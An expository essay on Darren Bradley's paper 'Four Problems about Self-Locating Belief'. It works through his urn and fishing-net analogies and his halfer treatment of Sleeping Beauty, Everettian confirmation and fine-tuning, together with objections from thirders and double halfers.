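# Darren Bradley's "Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief" and the halfer answer to Sleeping Beauty

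## How the way evidence is found changes what it shows

Darren Bradley's *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, a 2012 epistemology paper in the *Philosophical Review*, discusses four puzzles in which someone learns who, when or where they are and has to work out what this shows about the wider world. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman wakes without knowing what day it is and must say how likely it is that a coin landed heads. According to the Doomsday Argument, a person's place in the order of human births implies that humanity will probably end sooner than one would otherwise expect. On the fine-tuning argument, the fact that the constants of physics permit life is evidence for many universes. The last puzzle is whether measurements can count for or against the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe branches at each measurement and every possible result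 occurs on some branch.

Bradley argues that the four puzzles share one structure and that the ordinary theory of evidence can handle all of them. He thinks the puzzles arise from the way people get their evidence, not from self-location. He concludes that Beauty's confidence in heads should stay at 1/2, that the Doomsday Argument is valid, that fine-tuning does support many universes, and that a measurement result favours neither the Everett interpretation nor its chancy rival. He had worked out the underlying account of evidence in his Stanford dissertation, *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (2007), and had defended the same four positions in a June 2007 preprint, *Four Problems about Self-Locating Evidence*.

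### Beliefs about one's own place

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when the evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false; in symbols, E confirms H if and only if P(E | H) > P(E | not-H). Philosophers call these two probabilities likelihoods. Bayes' theorem turns them into a new credence, and where the old credence was 1/2 the sum is easy:

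P(H | E) = P(E | H) / [P(E | H) + P(E | not-H)]

Most discussions of confirmation concern beliefs whose truth never changes, such as the belief that a certain coin landed heads on a certain date. A self-locating belief, such as "today is Monday", is about the believer's own position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the idea with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped walking and dealt with the sack only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess.

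Self-locating beliefs can change in two ways. Sometimes the truth changes, as when a person stops believing at midnight that it is Monday and starts believing that it is Tuesday. A person can also discover something they were uncertain about, as when they check a watch to learn the time. Bradley considers only discoveries, and asks whether finding out where or when they are should also change a person's other beliefs.

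People disagree most sharply about Sleeping Beauty. Elga (2000) gave the puzzle its standard form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, and this version uses Bradley's names for the days. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her briefly on Monday, put her back to sleep, and erase her memory of waking. They wake her again on Tuesday if a fair coin lands tails, and let her sleep through if it lands heads. The two awakenings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows the whole plan. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

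Halfers answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing by waking. Thirders, including Elga, answer 1/3 because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, only about a third of all the awakenings would follow a heads toss, and Beauty can't tell which awakening this one is.

Two general principles underlie many of these disputes. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you count as relevantly like yourself. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. An example from Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, shows how the two differ. There are three equally likely worlds. The first has one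 person, in a black room; the second has one person, in a white room; the third has two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out the second world. Under SSA, the probability of seeing black is 1 in the first world and 2/3 in the third, so your credences become 3/5 for the first and 2/5 for the third. SIA also gives more weight to worlds with more observers. Since the third world has two people in your position and the first has one, your credences become 1/3 for the first and 2/3 for the third.

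The same reasoning applies to Beauty if each awakening counts as an observer. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) shows that SSA leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 and gives the Monday and Tuesday awakenings under tails 1/4 each, while SIA gives each of the three possible awakenings 1/3. Neither principle is generally accepted, and Isaacs and colleagues write that every precise theory they know of in this area faces very serious objections.

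### The net and the two procedures

Bradley begins with a fishing example rather than with either principle. In a 1939 passage reproduced by MacTutor, the history of mathematics archive at St Andrews, the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined an ichthyologist who generalises from the catch of a net that holds nothing under two inches long. An onlooker objects that the net can't hold smaller creatures, and the ichthyologist replies that what his net can't catch isn't fish. Eddington meant the net to stand for the senses and intellect with which physicists collect their knowledge. Bradley drops that comparison, changes the limit to six inches, and keeps a simpler point. A catch of long fish seems to show that the lake holds only long fish, until you learn that short ones would have slipped through the net.

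The effect can be enormous. In the dissertation, Bradley quotes a version by Elliott Sober in which a fisherman catches 50 fish, all more than ten inches long. One hypothesis is that every fish in the lake is that long, and another is that only half are. If the 50 fish are a random sample from a large lake, the catch is certain on the first hypothesis and has a chance of roughly one in 10¹⁵ on the second. If the net cannot hold anything shorter and stays in the water until it contains 50 fish, the catch is certain on both hypotheses and so doesn't support either over the other.

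The selection procedure is the way a sample comes out of a population, and Bradley needs only two kinds. A random procedure gives each member of the population an equal chance of selection. A procedure is biased toward a property *p* when it is certain to select something with *p* if anything in the population has *p*:

Pr(an object with *p* is selected | something in the population has *p*) = 1

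Bradley's sense of "biased" is stronger than the everyday one, and it differs slightly from what Eddington's net does. The net guarantees that any fish it catches is long, whereas Bradley's biased procedure guarantees that a long fish turns up if there is one, and does not by itself specify what happens if there is none. Bradley notes this difference in a footnote. He uses the net to illustrate the general lesson and two urns to make the actual argument.

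### Two urns

In both of Bradley's urn cases, a fair coin decides how many balls go into the urn. If it lands tails, one large ball and one small ball go in. If it lands heads, only one ball goes in. In Certain Small Ball, that single ball is always small. In Uncertain Small Ball, a second fair coin decides whether it is large or small. One ball then comes out of the urn, and it is small. The question is whether this should change one's initial credence of 1/2 that the urn held one ball.

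Shaking an urn until a ball drops out is a random procedure if the hole is wide enough for either ball, but it is biased toward smallness if only a small ball fits through.

In Certain Small Ball with the wide hole, a small ball was certain to come out if the coin landed heads, because the urn held nothing else. If the coin landed tails, the large ball could have come out instead, so the chance of a small ball was 1/2. Seeing a small ball therefore raises credence in the one-ball hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/3. With the narrow hole, only a small ball can come out, and the urn contains one however the coin landed. Both likelihoods are then 1, so credence stays at 1/2, and it would stay there however many large balls were added under either hypothesis.

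Uncertain Small Ball reverses the pattern. With the narrow hole, a small ball is certain to appear on tails, when there are two balls. On heads, when there is only one, a small ball appears only if the second coin toss resulted in one, which has probability 1/2. Seeing a small ball therefore raises the probability of two balls to 2/3. With the wide hole, the chance of a small ball is 1/2 on heads, because of the second coin, and 1/2 on tails, because of the draw, so seeing one doesn't change the probability of either hypothesis.

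Bradley then assigns each of his four problems to one of the four combinations. The table also lists the credences that follow from a starting credence of 1/2.

| | Something is certain to have the property | Perhaps nothing has the property |
|---|---|---|
| **Random procedure** | Favours one ball (1/2 → 2/3). *Doomsday Argument* | Favours neither (1/2). *Everettian quantum mechanics* |
| **Biased procedure** | Favours neither (1/2). *Sleeping Beauty* | Favours two balls (1/2 → 2/3). *Fine-tuning* |

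Bradley's dissertation contains an earlier form of the table, with playing cards instead of balls and the word "persistent" instead of "biased". Bradley is more cautious there in two places. In the box for a random procedure and a property that perhaps nothing has, he wrote "undetermined", because the effect of random evidence depends on the proportion of things with the property on each hypothesis. The two proportions happen to match in Uncertain Small Ball. If the second coin were weighted to produce a small ball 70% of the time, drawing a small ball at random would favour heads, raising its probability to 7/12. He also warned that the Doomsday box holds only for small cases like one against two. If the smaller population has 10 members, one of them with the property, and the larger has 20, 19 of them with it, then randomly selecting a member with the property favours the larger population,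 even though both populations were certain to contain such a member.

The dissertation also classifies pieces of evidence, while the article classifies problems. The dissertation's approach is more exact, because "I'm awake", "it's Monday" and "I see red paper" (from a variant of the experiment with coloured papers) all belong to Sleeping Beauty but fall into three different categories.

Other procedures are possible too. Bradley remarks that persistence comes in degrees, and for the urns we can measure it by the chance *b* that the small ball comes out when both balls are in the urn. A random procedure has *b* = 1/2 and a fully biased one has *b* = 1. In Certain Small Ball, the credence that there is one ball becomes 1/(1 + *b*). In Uncertain Small Ball, the credence that there are two becomes *b*/(*b* + 1/2). At *b* = 3/4 these are 4/7 and 3/5. The rows of the table correspond to two values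 of *b*, and a person with no view about *b* cannot work out the credence in either case.

### What the observer has learned

For each of the four problems, Bradley states the evidence in three successive ways. For fine-tuning, the first statement is that some universe has constants that permit life. The second is that *this* universe has them. The third is that I have learned, by a procedure biased toward universes with such constants, that this universe has them. He holds that only the third expresses all the person's evidence.

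The first statement leaves out too much. Isaacs and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Roger White. Suppose I wonder why I feel sick today, and somebody suggests that perhaps Adam got drunk last night. If I knew only that someone was sick, that would be some evidence that Adam got drunk. But I know that I am the sick person, and my sickness isn't evidence about Adam's drinking. Replacing specific evidence with a vaguer claim that follows from it can create support that the specific evidence doesn't provide.

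The second statement is specific enough but omits the procedure, which matters because something can be true without anyone learning it. A small ball can be in the urn when the large one drops out. In Bradley's everyday example, you look at your watch and see that it is 12:30, but you could have slept through 12:30 and woken to read 12:31. This difference is easy to miss in textbook cases. When a die lands on six in front of you, you see the six, so you can safely treat "it is a six" and "I learned that it is a six" as the same evidence. Bradley notes that the philosopher Ian Hacking called the step from one to the other a "trifling idealization".

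The way evidence is found matters when a hypothesis implies that there are two things to observe and the observer gets only one. In the dissertation's card example, a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, Alice holds either an ace or a king, with equal chance, and if it lands tails, she holds both. She says she has an ace. The natural calculation lowers credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, but it tacitly assumes that Alice would mention an ace whenever she had one. If she names a card from her hand at random, credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

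Bradley pointed out in *Confirmation in a Branching World* (2010) that assuming whatever is true gets learned means assuming a procedure biased toward the evidence, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is incoherent for one draw from a two-ball urn, because the draw would have to be certain to produce the small ball and also certain to produce the large one. Credence that the urn holds two balls would then rise to 2/3 whichever ball appeared, so one could raise it before looking. A coherent bias carries a risk of lowering that credence. With the narrow hole in Uncertain Small Ball, there is a 3/4 chance that a small ball appears and raises the credence to 2/3, and a 1/4 chance that nothing appears and the credence drops to zero. The average is 1/2, the same as the credence before the draw.

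The selection procedures so far have involved physical things, such as holes, nets and a woman choosing a card. Bradley concedes that "selection procedure" is a metaphor when someone finds out what day it is or which universe they inhabit. A literal procedure, such as drawing from an urn, produces objective chances. The metaphorical kind stands for subjective or inductive probabilities, meaning what the agent believes, or ought to believe, about how likely she was to learn this evidence if each hypothesis were true.

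This is a large concession. Anyone who doubts the value of *b* for an urn can measure the hole, but nobody drew Beauty's Monday out of anything, so there is nothing similar to measure. Calling her procedure "biased toward waking days" just means that she should have been certain of learning what she learned, whether the coin landed heads or tails. A thirder who disputes those likelihoods will also dispute the label, and the table can't settle the matter because it takes the label as its input. Bradley therefore has to justify his choice of procedure separately for each of his four problems, from the details of the case.

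## Sleeping Beauty: why Bradley says waking is no evidence

When Beauty wakes, she can truly think "I am awake today", where today is either Monday or Tuesday. Some thirders treat this as new evidence for tails, because the researchers wake her twice on tails and only once on heads. Bradley argues that it favours neither side. His argument has two premises:

1. However the coin lands, there is a day on which the researchers wake Beauty.
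2. If there is such a day, Beauty is certain to observe one.

Her full evidence, E, is that she has learned, by a procedure biased toward waking days, that she is awake today. Given the premises, she was bound to learn this on either result:

P(E | Heads) = P(E | Tails) = 1

Evidence that was certain on both hypotheses can't raise the probability of either, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

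In the urn version, small balls stand for waking days and large balls for sleeping days. The urn holds one of each if the coin lands heads and two small balls if it lands tails. Only small balls fit through the hole, so a small ball comes out either way. In Certain Small Ball, the urn held only one ball if the coin landed heads, but the extra large ball here makes no difference because it can't fit through the hole.

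Bradley aims the argument at Terence Horgan and Ruth Weintraub, who hold that waking gives Beauty new evidence for tails. He says he is not dealing with the many other arguments for 1/3, including Elga's. In a footnote he leaves open that "I'm awake" might support tails in some less straightforward way, though he doubts it. So if the argument works, it removes one reason for being a thirder.

### One likelihood decides the answer

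Bradley needs the biased procedure only for heads. On tails Beauty is awake on both days, so she would find herself awake today under any procedure. Let *q* be the probability that she finds herself awake today if the coin landed heads. Starting from 1/2, her credence in heads becomes

P(Heads | awake today) = *q* / (*q* + 1)

With Bradley's biased procedure, *q* = 1 and the answer is 1/2. If "today" were instead a random draw from Monday and Tuesday, the draw would land on the waking day half the time on heads, so *q* would be 1/2 and the answer 1/3. Bradley and his two opponents disagree only about the value of *q*.

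Hansen defends the random draw in *Existential Bias* (2023). In his model the coin and the day are independent, which gives four combinations with probability 1/4 each. Beauty would be asleep on Tuesday after heads, so finding herself awake rules that combination out. The other three then get 1/3 each, and only one of them includes heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Hansen notes that Horgan reached the same solution in 2004.

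Hansen also thinks that Bradley's second premise relies on an ambiguity. "I observe a waking day" can mean that I observe one at some time or that I am observing one now. If the coin landed heads, Beauty is certain to observe a waking day at some time. It doesn't follow that she is certain to be observing one now, since on heads she sleeps through Tuesday.

The objection is serious. If the premise is read as "at some time", it is true, but it concerns only the fact that Beauty wakes at some point, which she already knew on Sunday. Bradley himself rejects "there is a day on which I am woken" as too weak a statement of her evidence. If the premise is read as "now", it holds only if today could not have been a sleeping day, and nothing in the story guarantees that.

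A halfer can supply the missing assumption. Beauty has no credences while asleep, so she never treats "it is Tuesday and I am asleep" as a live possibility and then rules it out. On Sunday she knows it is Sunday, and when she wakes she knows she is awake. Hansen's four equal probabilities therefore describe a state of mind she is never in.

Hansen has two replies. First, he thinks people may legitimately ask what their credence would be if they set aside something they know, as scientists do when they ask whether an old observation supports a new theory. Second, he describes an observer who actually goes through the earlier stage. In Beauty's case, this observer is awake on both days but can't remember Monday on Tuesday. Before checking on Beauty, the observer gives each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. When he sees her awake, his credence in heads falls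 from 1/2 to 1/3. Hansen holds that Beauty should be willing to adopt the credences of a rational observer who knows everything she knows.

Bradley can still keep his premise, but only if the days Beauty sleeps through don't count as times at which she might have found herself. That view is reasonable, but a thirder has no reason to grant it, and Bradley doesn't argue for it in the sentence where he defends the bias.

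### Learning that it is Monday

Suppose the researchers now tell Beauty that it is Monday. On waking, a halfer gives 1/2 to heads on Monday and 1/4 to each of the two tails awakenings. The news rules out Tuesday, so

P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

David Lewis drew this conclusion in his 2001 reply to Elga, and Bradley accepts it. The calculation is the same as for drawing a small ball through the wide hole in Certain Small Ball, because Monday was certain given heads and had only an even chance given tails. The figure would change if the tails credence were split unevenly between Monday and Tuesday, but it would stay above 1/2 as long as Tuesday had some probability.

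Double halfers keep the credence in heads at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Chris Meacham reached this view in 2008 from a general rule that learning one's location should never change one's credence in a fact that isn't about location, unless it rules that fact out. Monday is compatible with both heads and tails, so the rule leaves both credences unchanged. The drawback is that Beauty can't update in the ordinary way, since removing Tuesday from the credences above always raises the credence in heads above 1/2.

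| | Sunday | On waking | Told it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thirder** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **Lewis and Bradley** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Double halfer** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The figure of 2/3 looks especially strange if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, which they can do because they don't need the result until Tuesday morning. On Monday, knowing what day it is, Beauty would think that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet is twice as likely to land heads as tails.

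### Elga's argument and the evidence Beauty loses

Elga's argument for 1/3 relies on the Principal Principle, which says that if you know the chance of an event and have no inadmissible evidence, your credence should equal that chance. Inadmissible evidence is evidence that justifies a credence different from the known chance, such as a glimpse of how the coin landed.

Wilson's *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (2014) restates the argument with three assumptions. The first is the Principal Principle, together with the claim that nobody can have inadmissible evidence about a future toss without precognition or some other backwards causation. The second is that the time of the toss doesn't affect what Beauty should believe, as long as the researchers have the result by Tuesday morning. The third is that if the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely.

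For a toss on Monday night, these give the following credences when she wakes:

- Cr(Heads | Monday) = 1/2, because the toss is still to come and the coin is fair.
- Cr(Heads | Tuesday) = 0, because she wakes on Tuesday only after tails.
- Cr(Tuesday) > 0, because she can't tell which day it is.

Beauty's credence in heads is an average of 1/2 and 0, with some weight on the 0, so it must be below 1/2, which contradicts the halfer answer. Heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are equally likely, so each gets 1/3. Because the time of the toss makes no difference, the same answer holds when the researchers toss the coin on Sunday.

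Wilson accepts much of Bradley's account of evidence. He agrees that what Beauty sees after waking, such as a coloured paper, doesn't support tails. He thinks her credence in heads falls because she *loses* evidence overnight, since she no longer knows what day it is, as she did on Sunday.

People often lose track of the date without changing their minds about coins, and Wilson recognises that he has to explain why this case is different. He calls an outcome "effectively chancy" for a person if it is or was a matter of chance and the person has no evidence that is, or might be, inadmissible. On Sunday the toss is effectively chancy for Beauty. When she wakes, it might be Tuesday, and being awake on Tuesday would prove that the coin landed tails. She can no longer be sure that she lacks inadmissible evidence, so the Principal Principle no longer requires her credence in heads to be 1/2. She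 has such evidence only if the coin landed tails, so her credence in tails rises. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can again be sure that she has no inadmissible evidence, and her credence returns to 1/2.

This exposes a gap in the no-evidence argument. Equal likelihoods show that waking doesn't change Beauty's credence in heads, but they don't show that it was still 1/2 after she lost track of the day. Wilson's account of lost evidence doesn't produce 1/3 by itself either. He also needs Elga's calculation, which assumes that Beauty's credence in heads, given that it is Monday, is 1/2.

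### The imperfect crystal ball

Bradley (2014), in a reply to Wilson with the same main title, rejects that premise. He keeps the Principal Principle and says that "today is Monday" is inadmissible evidence, even about a coin nobody has tossed yet. Wilson had called it crazy to give a future fair toss a 2/3 probability of heads. Bradley admits that this is odd but replies that Beauty is in an odd position, and he gives an example to make the result easier to accept.

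If a crystal ball shows a picture of heads when a coin will land heads, and nothing when it will land tails, then a blank ball is evidence for tails. To see this, you have to consider what else the ball could have shown. Someone who doesn't might wrongly conclude that the ball isn't working, that they therefore have no inadmissible evidence, and that their credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

Bradley thinks thirders make the same mistake about Monday. When Beauty is about to learn what day it is, she could hear "Monday" or "Tuesday". Hearing "Tuesday" would prove tails, so hearing "Monday" supports heads.

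The crystal ball analogy does show that learning that it is Monday should raise Beauty's credence in heads, since learning that it is Tuesday would lower it. But thirders already agree, because on their view the news raises her credence from 1/3 to 1/2. The analogy doesn't establish what her credence was before the news. To get 2/3, Bradley has to assume that it was 1/2 when she woke, which is the conclusion that Elga's argument challenges.

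The ball also differs from the calendar because what it shows depends on how the coin will land, while Monday arrives either way. The ball therefore involves the kind of precognition that Wilson says inadmissible evidence about the future requires. A nurse who has stayed awake since Sunday also knows that it is Monday, and she should clearly give heads on the coming toss a probability of 1/2. Bradley can say that Beauty, unlike the nurse, might have been about to hear "Tuesday". But once Beauty has heard "Monday", she and the nurse know the same things about the coin, the plan and the day, so Bradley has to explain why her earlier uncertainty should still matter.

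So the example shows that Bradley's position is coherent, but it gives a thirder little reason to adopt it. Bradley writes that neither side has a knock-down argument and that Lewis's position still seems to him the most reasonable.

### Objections to other halfers

Several well-known objections to halfers depend on an updating rule that Bradley doesn't use. In Dorr's *A challenge for halfers*, Beauty sees the weather through a skylight when she wakes. Each day's weather is independently one of *n* equally likely kinds. Suppose she sees rain. A halfer who updates only on "I wake at least once while it is raining" must favour tails, since two awakenings give two chances of rain. Her credence in heads becomes *n*/(3*n* − 1), which is 2/5 for two kinds of weather and approaches 1/3 as the number grows. Real awakenings always differ in some detail, such as the noise of the traffic, so this halfer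 would almost always come close to the thirder's answer.

Dorr adds a version in which Beauty wakes with her eyes closed. Her credence would start at 1/2 even though she knew that seeing any weather would lower it, which seems absurd. Bradley avoids both problems. On his account, Beauty learns by a random procedure that it is raining *today*, and the probability of that is 1/*n* whether there are two awakenings or one, so her credence stays at 1/2.

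Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues against a related rule, under which Beauty eliminates the possible worlds that her evidence excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. In the example, researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, without telling her which coin she is seeing. If she sees heads, her credence that the coins match should be 1/2. But the rule eliminates only the world with two tails and assigns 1/3 to each of the other three, so her credence in a match is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she saw tails, so she would know in advance that her credence would drop whatever she saw.

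Conitzer shows that a halfer can avoid the problem by treating the present awakening as a random draw from the awakenings that actually occur, which is close to Bradley's approach. Beauty is certain to see heads if both coins land heads, and has a 1/2 chance of seeing heads if only one does. Given that she sees heads, the probability that the coins match is then 1/2.

On this reply, what Beauty should believe after seeing heads depends on what would have happened on a tails day, even though she can tell that today isn't one. Suppose the researchers let her sleep through any day whose coin landed tails. Then she sees heads every time she wakes, and the same method gives 1/3 for a match. Bradley's fishing net analogy makes this dependence less surprising, but a thirder gets 1/2 in both versions and has no such dependence to explain.

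Another objection to Lewis's 2/3 applies directly to Bradley. On Sunday, Beauty knows that she will have credence 2/3 in heads once she hears that it is Monday, however the coin lands, but her credence stays at 1/2. This violates the Reflection Principle, on which you should already have any credence you are certain you will have tomorrow. Conitzer, citing Kai Draper and Joel Pust, notes that a bookmaker can exploit the change. On Sunday, Beauty would pay $30 for a bet that returns $60 on tails. On Monday, after hearing the day, she would pay $40 for a bet that returns $60 on heads. She would then have spent $70 to get back $60, whichever way the coin lands. The thirder's credence also changes between Sunday and Monday, but a bookmaker could exploit that only by offering the second bet just on Mondays, using knowledge of the day that Beauty doesn't have.

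Double halfers avoid this problem, but Michael Titelbaum found a different one for them in 2012. In his version, the researchers toss one coin on Monday, which decides whether Beauty wakes on Tuesday, and another on Tuesday, which affects nothing. When she wakes, a halfer gives credence 1/2 to heads and Monday, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday. Her credence that *today's* coin lands heads is then 1/2 plus half of the 1/4 for Tuesday, or 5/8. A thirder gives each of the three possibilities 1/3, so her credence is 1/3 plus half of 1/3, or 1/2.

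Pust has argued that this problem isn't specific to halfers. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies that it is not a problem for thirders, while double halfers must treat the same evidence as admissible for Monday's toss and inadmissible for today's.

Bradley also gets 5/8, but for him it fits with his other credences. He expects to move to 2/3 if he learns that today is Monday and to 1/2 if he learns that it is Tuesday, and the average of these, weighted by the probability of each day, is 5/8. A double halfer expects to move to 1/2 either way, which makes a starting credence of 5/8 hard to justify. Bradley cites Titelbaum's result as a sign that double halfers still face an embarrassing consequence even though they reject the 2/3.

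### An outsider who finds Beauty awake

A more recent argument for 1/3 also concerns whether waking is evidence. In *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, a University of York doctoral thesis, Walleghem (2026) imagines an outsider, Prince Probability, who knows the plan but not the day and visits Beauty's sealed laboratory at an arbitrary moment during the 48-hour experiment. Walleghem first gave the argument in a 2024 note, *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*.

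If each awakening lasts *z* hours, the Prince has a *z*/48 chance of finding Beauty awake on heads and a 2*z*/48 chance on tails. Finding her awake therefore lowers his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, however long the awakenings are. Finding her asleep raises it to about 0.505 if awakenings last one hour, and to about 0.93 if they last 23 hours. Walleghem argues that the visit gives Beauty no useful information about the coin, so if she and the Prince agree when they meet, her credence in heads must already have been 1/3.

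Bradley can accept the Prince's calculation. The Prince's procedure is random because he could have found Beauty asleep, whereas Beauty could never have found herself asleep. But the two can talk and share everything they know, and on Bradley's method they still disagree. For Beauty, the chance that the Prince turns up during this awakening is *z*/48 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 while his stays at 1/3. Conitzer reports that John Pittard found a similar disagreement in another case and accepted it, arguing that the same evidence can sometimes support different beliefs for different people. Someone who can't accept that has a strong reason to reject Bradley's answer.

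Halfers can restore agreement between Beauty and the Prince by counting him among the observers she might have been, but then they have to give up the answer 1/2. In an earlier case in Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the Prince takes part in the experiment and wakes on both days, with his memory of Monday erased. Beauty then has one of the three awakenings if the coin lands heads, and two of the four if it lands tails. With both people in the reference class, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives Beauty a credence of 2/5 in heads, and the Prince has the same credence once he sees her awake. Her credence approaches 1/3 as more of other people's awakenings are included in the reference class.

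## Everettian quantum mechanics and fine-tuning: the test of consistency

Bradley also argues against thirders on grounds outside the Sleeping Beauty problem. If the four problems share one structure, then reasoning that gives 1/3 for Beauty should also give acceptable results in physics. He argues that some well-known thirder reasoning does not.

### Naive Confirmation

Suppose a physicist measures the spin of a particle, and quantum mechanics gives "Up" and "Down" equal chances. On the one-outcome view, which Bradley calls stochastic quantum mechanics, only one result occurs, and chance determines which. On the Everett interpretation, both results occur, each in a separate branch with a physicist who sees it. Everettians offer this as an interpretation of the same theory, so an ordinary laboratory result should not favour either view.

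There is a tempting argument that it does. The physicist sees Up and infers that there is a branch on which Up occurs. That was certain if Everett is right and had a probability of 1/2 otherwise. If she began with credence 1/2 in each view, then

P(Everett | Up occurs on some branch) = 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

The calculation would be the same if she had seen Down. Each further measurement doubles the odds, so after ten measurements the odds are 1,024 to 1 and her credence in Everett is above 0.999, whatever the results were. Bradley calls this Naive Confirmation.

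He considers it absurd, and the evidence doesn't even have to come from a laboratory. If it is raining, there was some chance, however small, that quantum events would have kept the day dry, so the rain also counts in Everett's favour. The ancients could have found overwhelming evidence for branching "merely by realizing it was a logical possibility and observing the weather". Even someone who started with a credence of 10⁻²⁰ would think Everett more likely than not after 67 even splits, and Wilson points out that branching happens all the time. The philosopher Huw Price, worried by this result, suggested that Bayesian confirmation theory doesn't apply to the Everett interpretation at all.

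### Finding out which branch one is on

Bradley thinks the mistake is in the description of the evidence, not in the theory of confirmation. He told Richard Marshall, in the interview *Epistemology, Probable Belief and Carnap*, that nobody has a God-like view of every branch. The physicist has learned that Up occurred on *this* branch.

Imagine her after the measurement but before she looks at the result. If Everett is right, she could be on either branch, and Up could occur on the other one without her seeing it. The procedure is therefore not biased toward Up. If the branches are on a par, she should treat it as random, which gives

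P(I learn that Up occurs on this branch | Everett) = P(I learn that Up occurs on this branch | one outcome) = 1/2

So the result favours neither view, just as a small ball from the wide hole favoured neither hypothesis in Uncertain Small Ball. For Naive Confirmation to hold, the procedure would have to be biased toward Up and Down at once, which is as incoherent as a single draw certain to produce both balls.

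Someone might object that this branch could not have been any other branch, so "this is the Up branch" has probability 1. Bradley replies that the relevant probabilities are the physicist's credences, and she can't be certain which branch she is on until she looks.

Most measurements are not evenly balanced. Suppose Up has a 70% chance on the one-outcome view. Everettians then give the Up branch a weight of 0.7, which plays the role of chance. If the physicist's credence that she is on the Up branch matches its weight, the likelihood of seeing Up is 0.7 on both views, and seeing Up again favours neither.

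If she instead divided her credence evenly between the two branches, seeing Up would lower her credence in Everett from 1/2 to 5/12, and seeing Down would raise it to 5/8. A run of 100 such measurements with 70 Ups would favour the one-outcome view by about 3,700 to 1. In his 2010 paper, Bradley defended an even division for observers who can't tell their situations apart, but limited his argument to branches of equal weight. Wilson called that principle "a poisoned chalice for Everettians", because it conflicts with the weights whenever they are unequal. Bradley's 2012 article no longer needs the principle, but he doesn't explain why weights should guide credence. He describes this as a central problem for Everettians and leaves it to them.

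For unequal branches, Bradley's result therefore depends on whether weights can play the role of chances. If they can, ordinary confirmation theory works in a branching world. His diagnosis of Naive Confirmation is more secure. Even if credence is divided equally among the branches, some results count for Everett and others count against it, so confirmation is not automatic.

### The coloured papers

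Titelbaum's *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008) adds coloured papers to Sleeping Beauty. A friend on the experimental team rolls a fair die. If the number is odd, he puts out a red paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, he reverses the order. Beauty knows this, and sees a paper each time she wakes. If the coin landed heads, she sleeps through Tuesday and sees only Monday's paper.

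Titelbaum thinks the original puzzle is hard because Beauty has no way to pick out the present day except with words like "today", whose reference has changed since Sunday. The papers give her one. If she sees red, today is "the red paper day", and she can update her Sunday credences on the claim that she wakes on the red paper day. That was certain if the coin landed tails and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed heads:

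P(Heads | Beauty wakes on the red paper day) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

A blue paper also gives 1/3. Titelbaum then argues that the answer must be 1/3 even before she looks. She knows she is about to see exactly one of the two colours, and her credence in heads is 1/3 whether she supposes it will be red or blue. He concludes that the answer is also 1/3 in the original problem, since the die has nothing to do with the coin.

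Bradley replies by replacing the papers with spin results. "An Up branch is observed" is certain on the Everett view and has a probability of 1/2 on the other view, and the same is true of Down. Titelbaum's calculation would then raise credence in Everett to 2/3 whatever the physicist saw, which is Naive Confirmation. Bradley treats the papers as he treats spin. Beauty learns by a random procedure that *today* is a red paper day, which has a probability of 1/2 on both heads and tails, so the paper supports neither heads nor tails.

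The two calculations are the same, so a thirder who relies on this argument needs to explain why it fails for physics. But Bradley's alternative doesn't establish 1/2 for Beauty. If her credence was already 1/3 before she saw the paper, as Titelbaum says, it stays at 1/3.

### Whether chance makes the difference

The same limitation affects Bradley's treatment of Everett. He shows that the physicist's credence is the same just before and just after she looks at the result, but this doesn't show that the earlier branching left it unchanged. Thirders think that Beauty should favour tails as soon as she wakes, before she sees any paper. By analogy, the physicist should favour Everett as soon as she has made the measurement, before she sees the result. Peter Lewis drew this parallel in 2007 and concluded that Everettians must be halfers, which he considered a problem for their view. Bradley accepts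 the parallel but considers it a problem for thirders, who must either accept that evidence for Everett is easy to get or explain why the analogy fails.

Wilson accepts Bradley's account of what the physicist learns by looking, but he thinks the analogy fails because the two cases differ with respect to chance. His own argument for 1/3 assumes that Beauty is no longer sure that she lacks inadmissible evidence about a chancy coin toss. No chance process decided whether the Everett interpretation is true, and the physicist knows this. Measuring the spin therefore can't make her lose the same kind of certainty, and her credence in Everett should not change.

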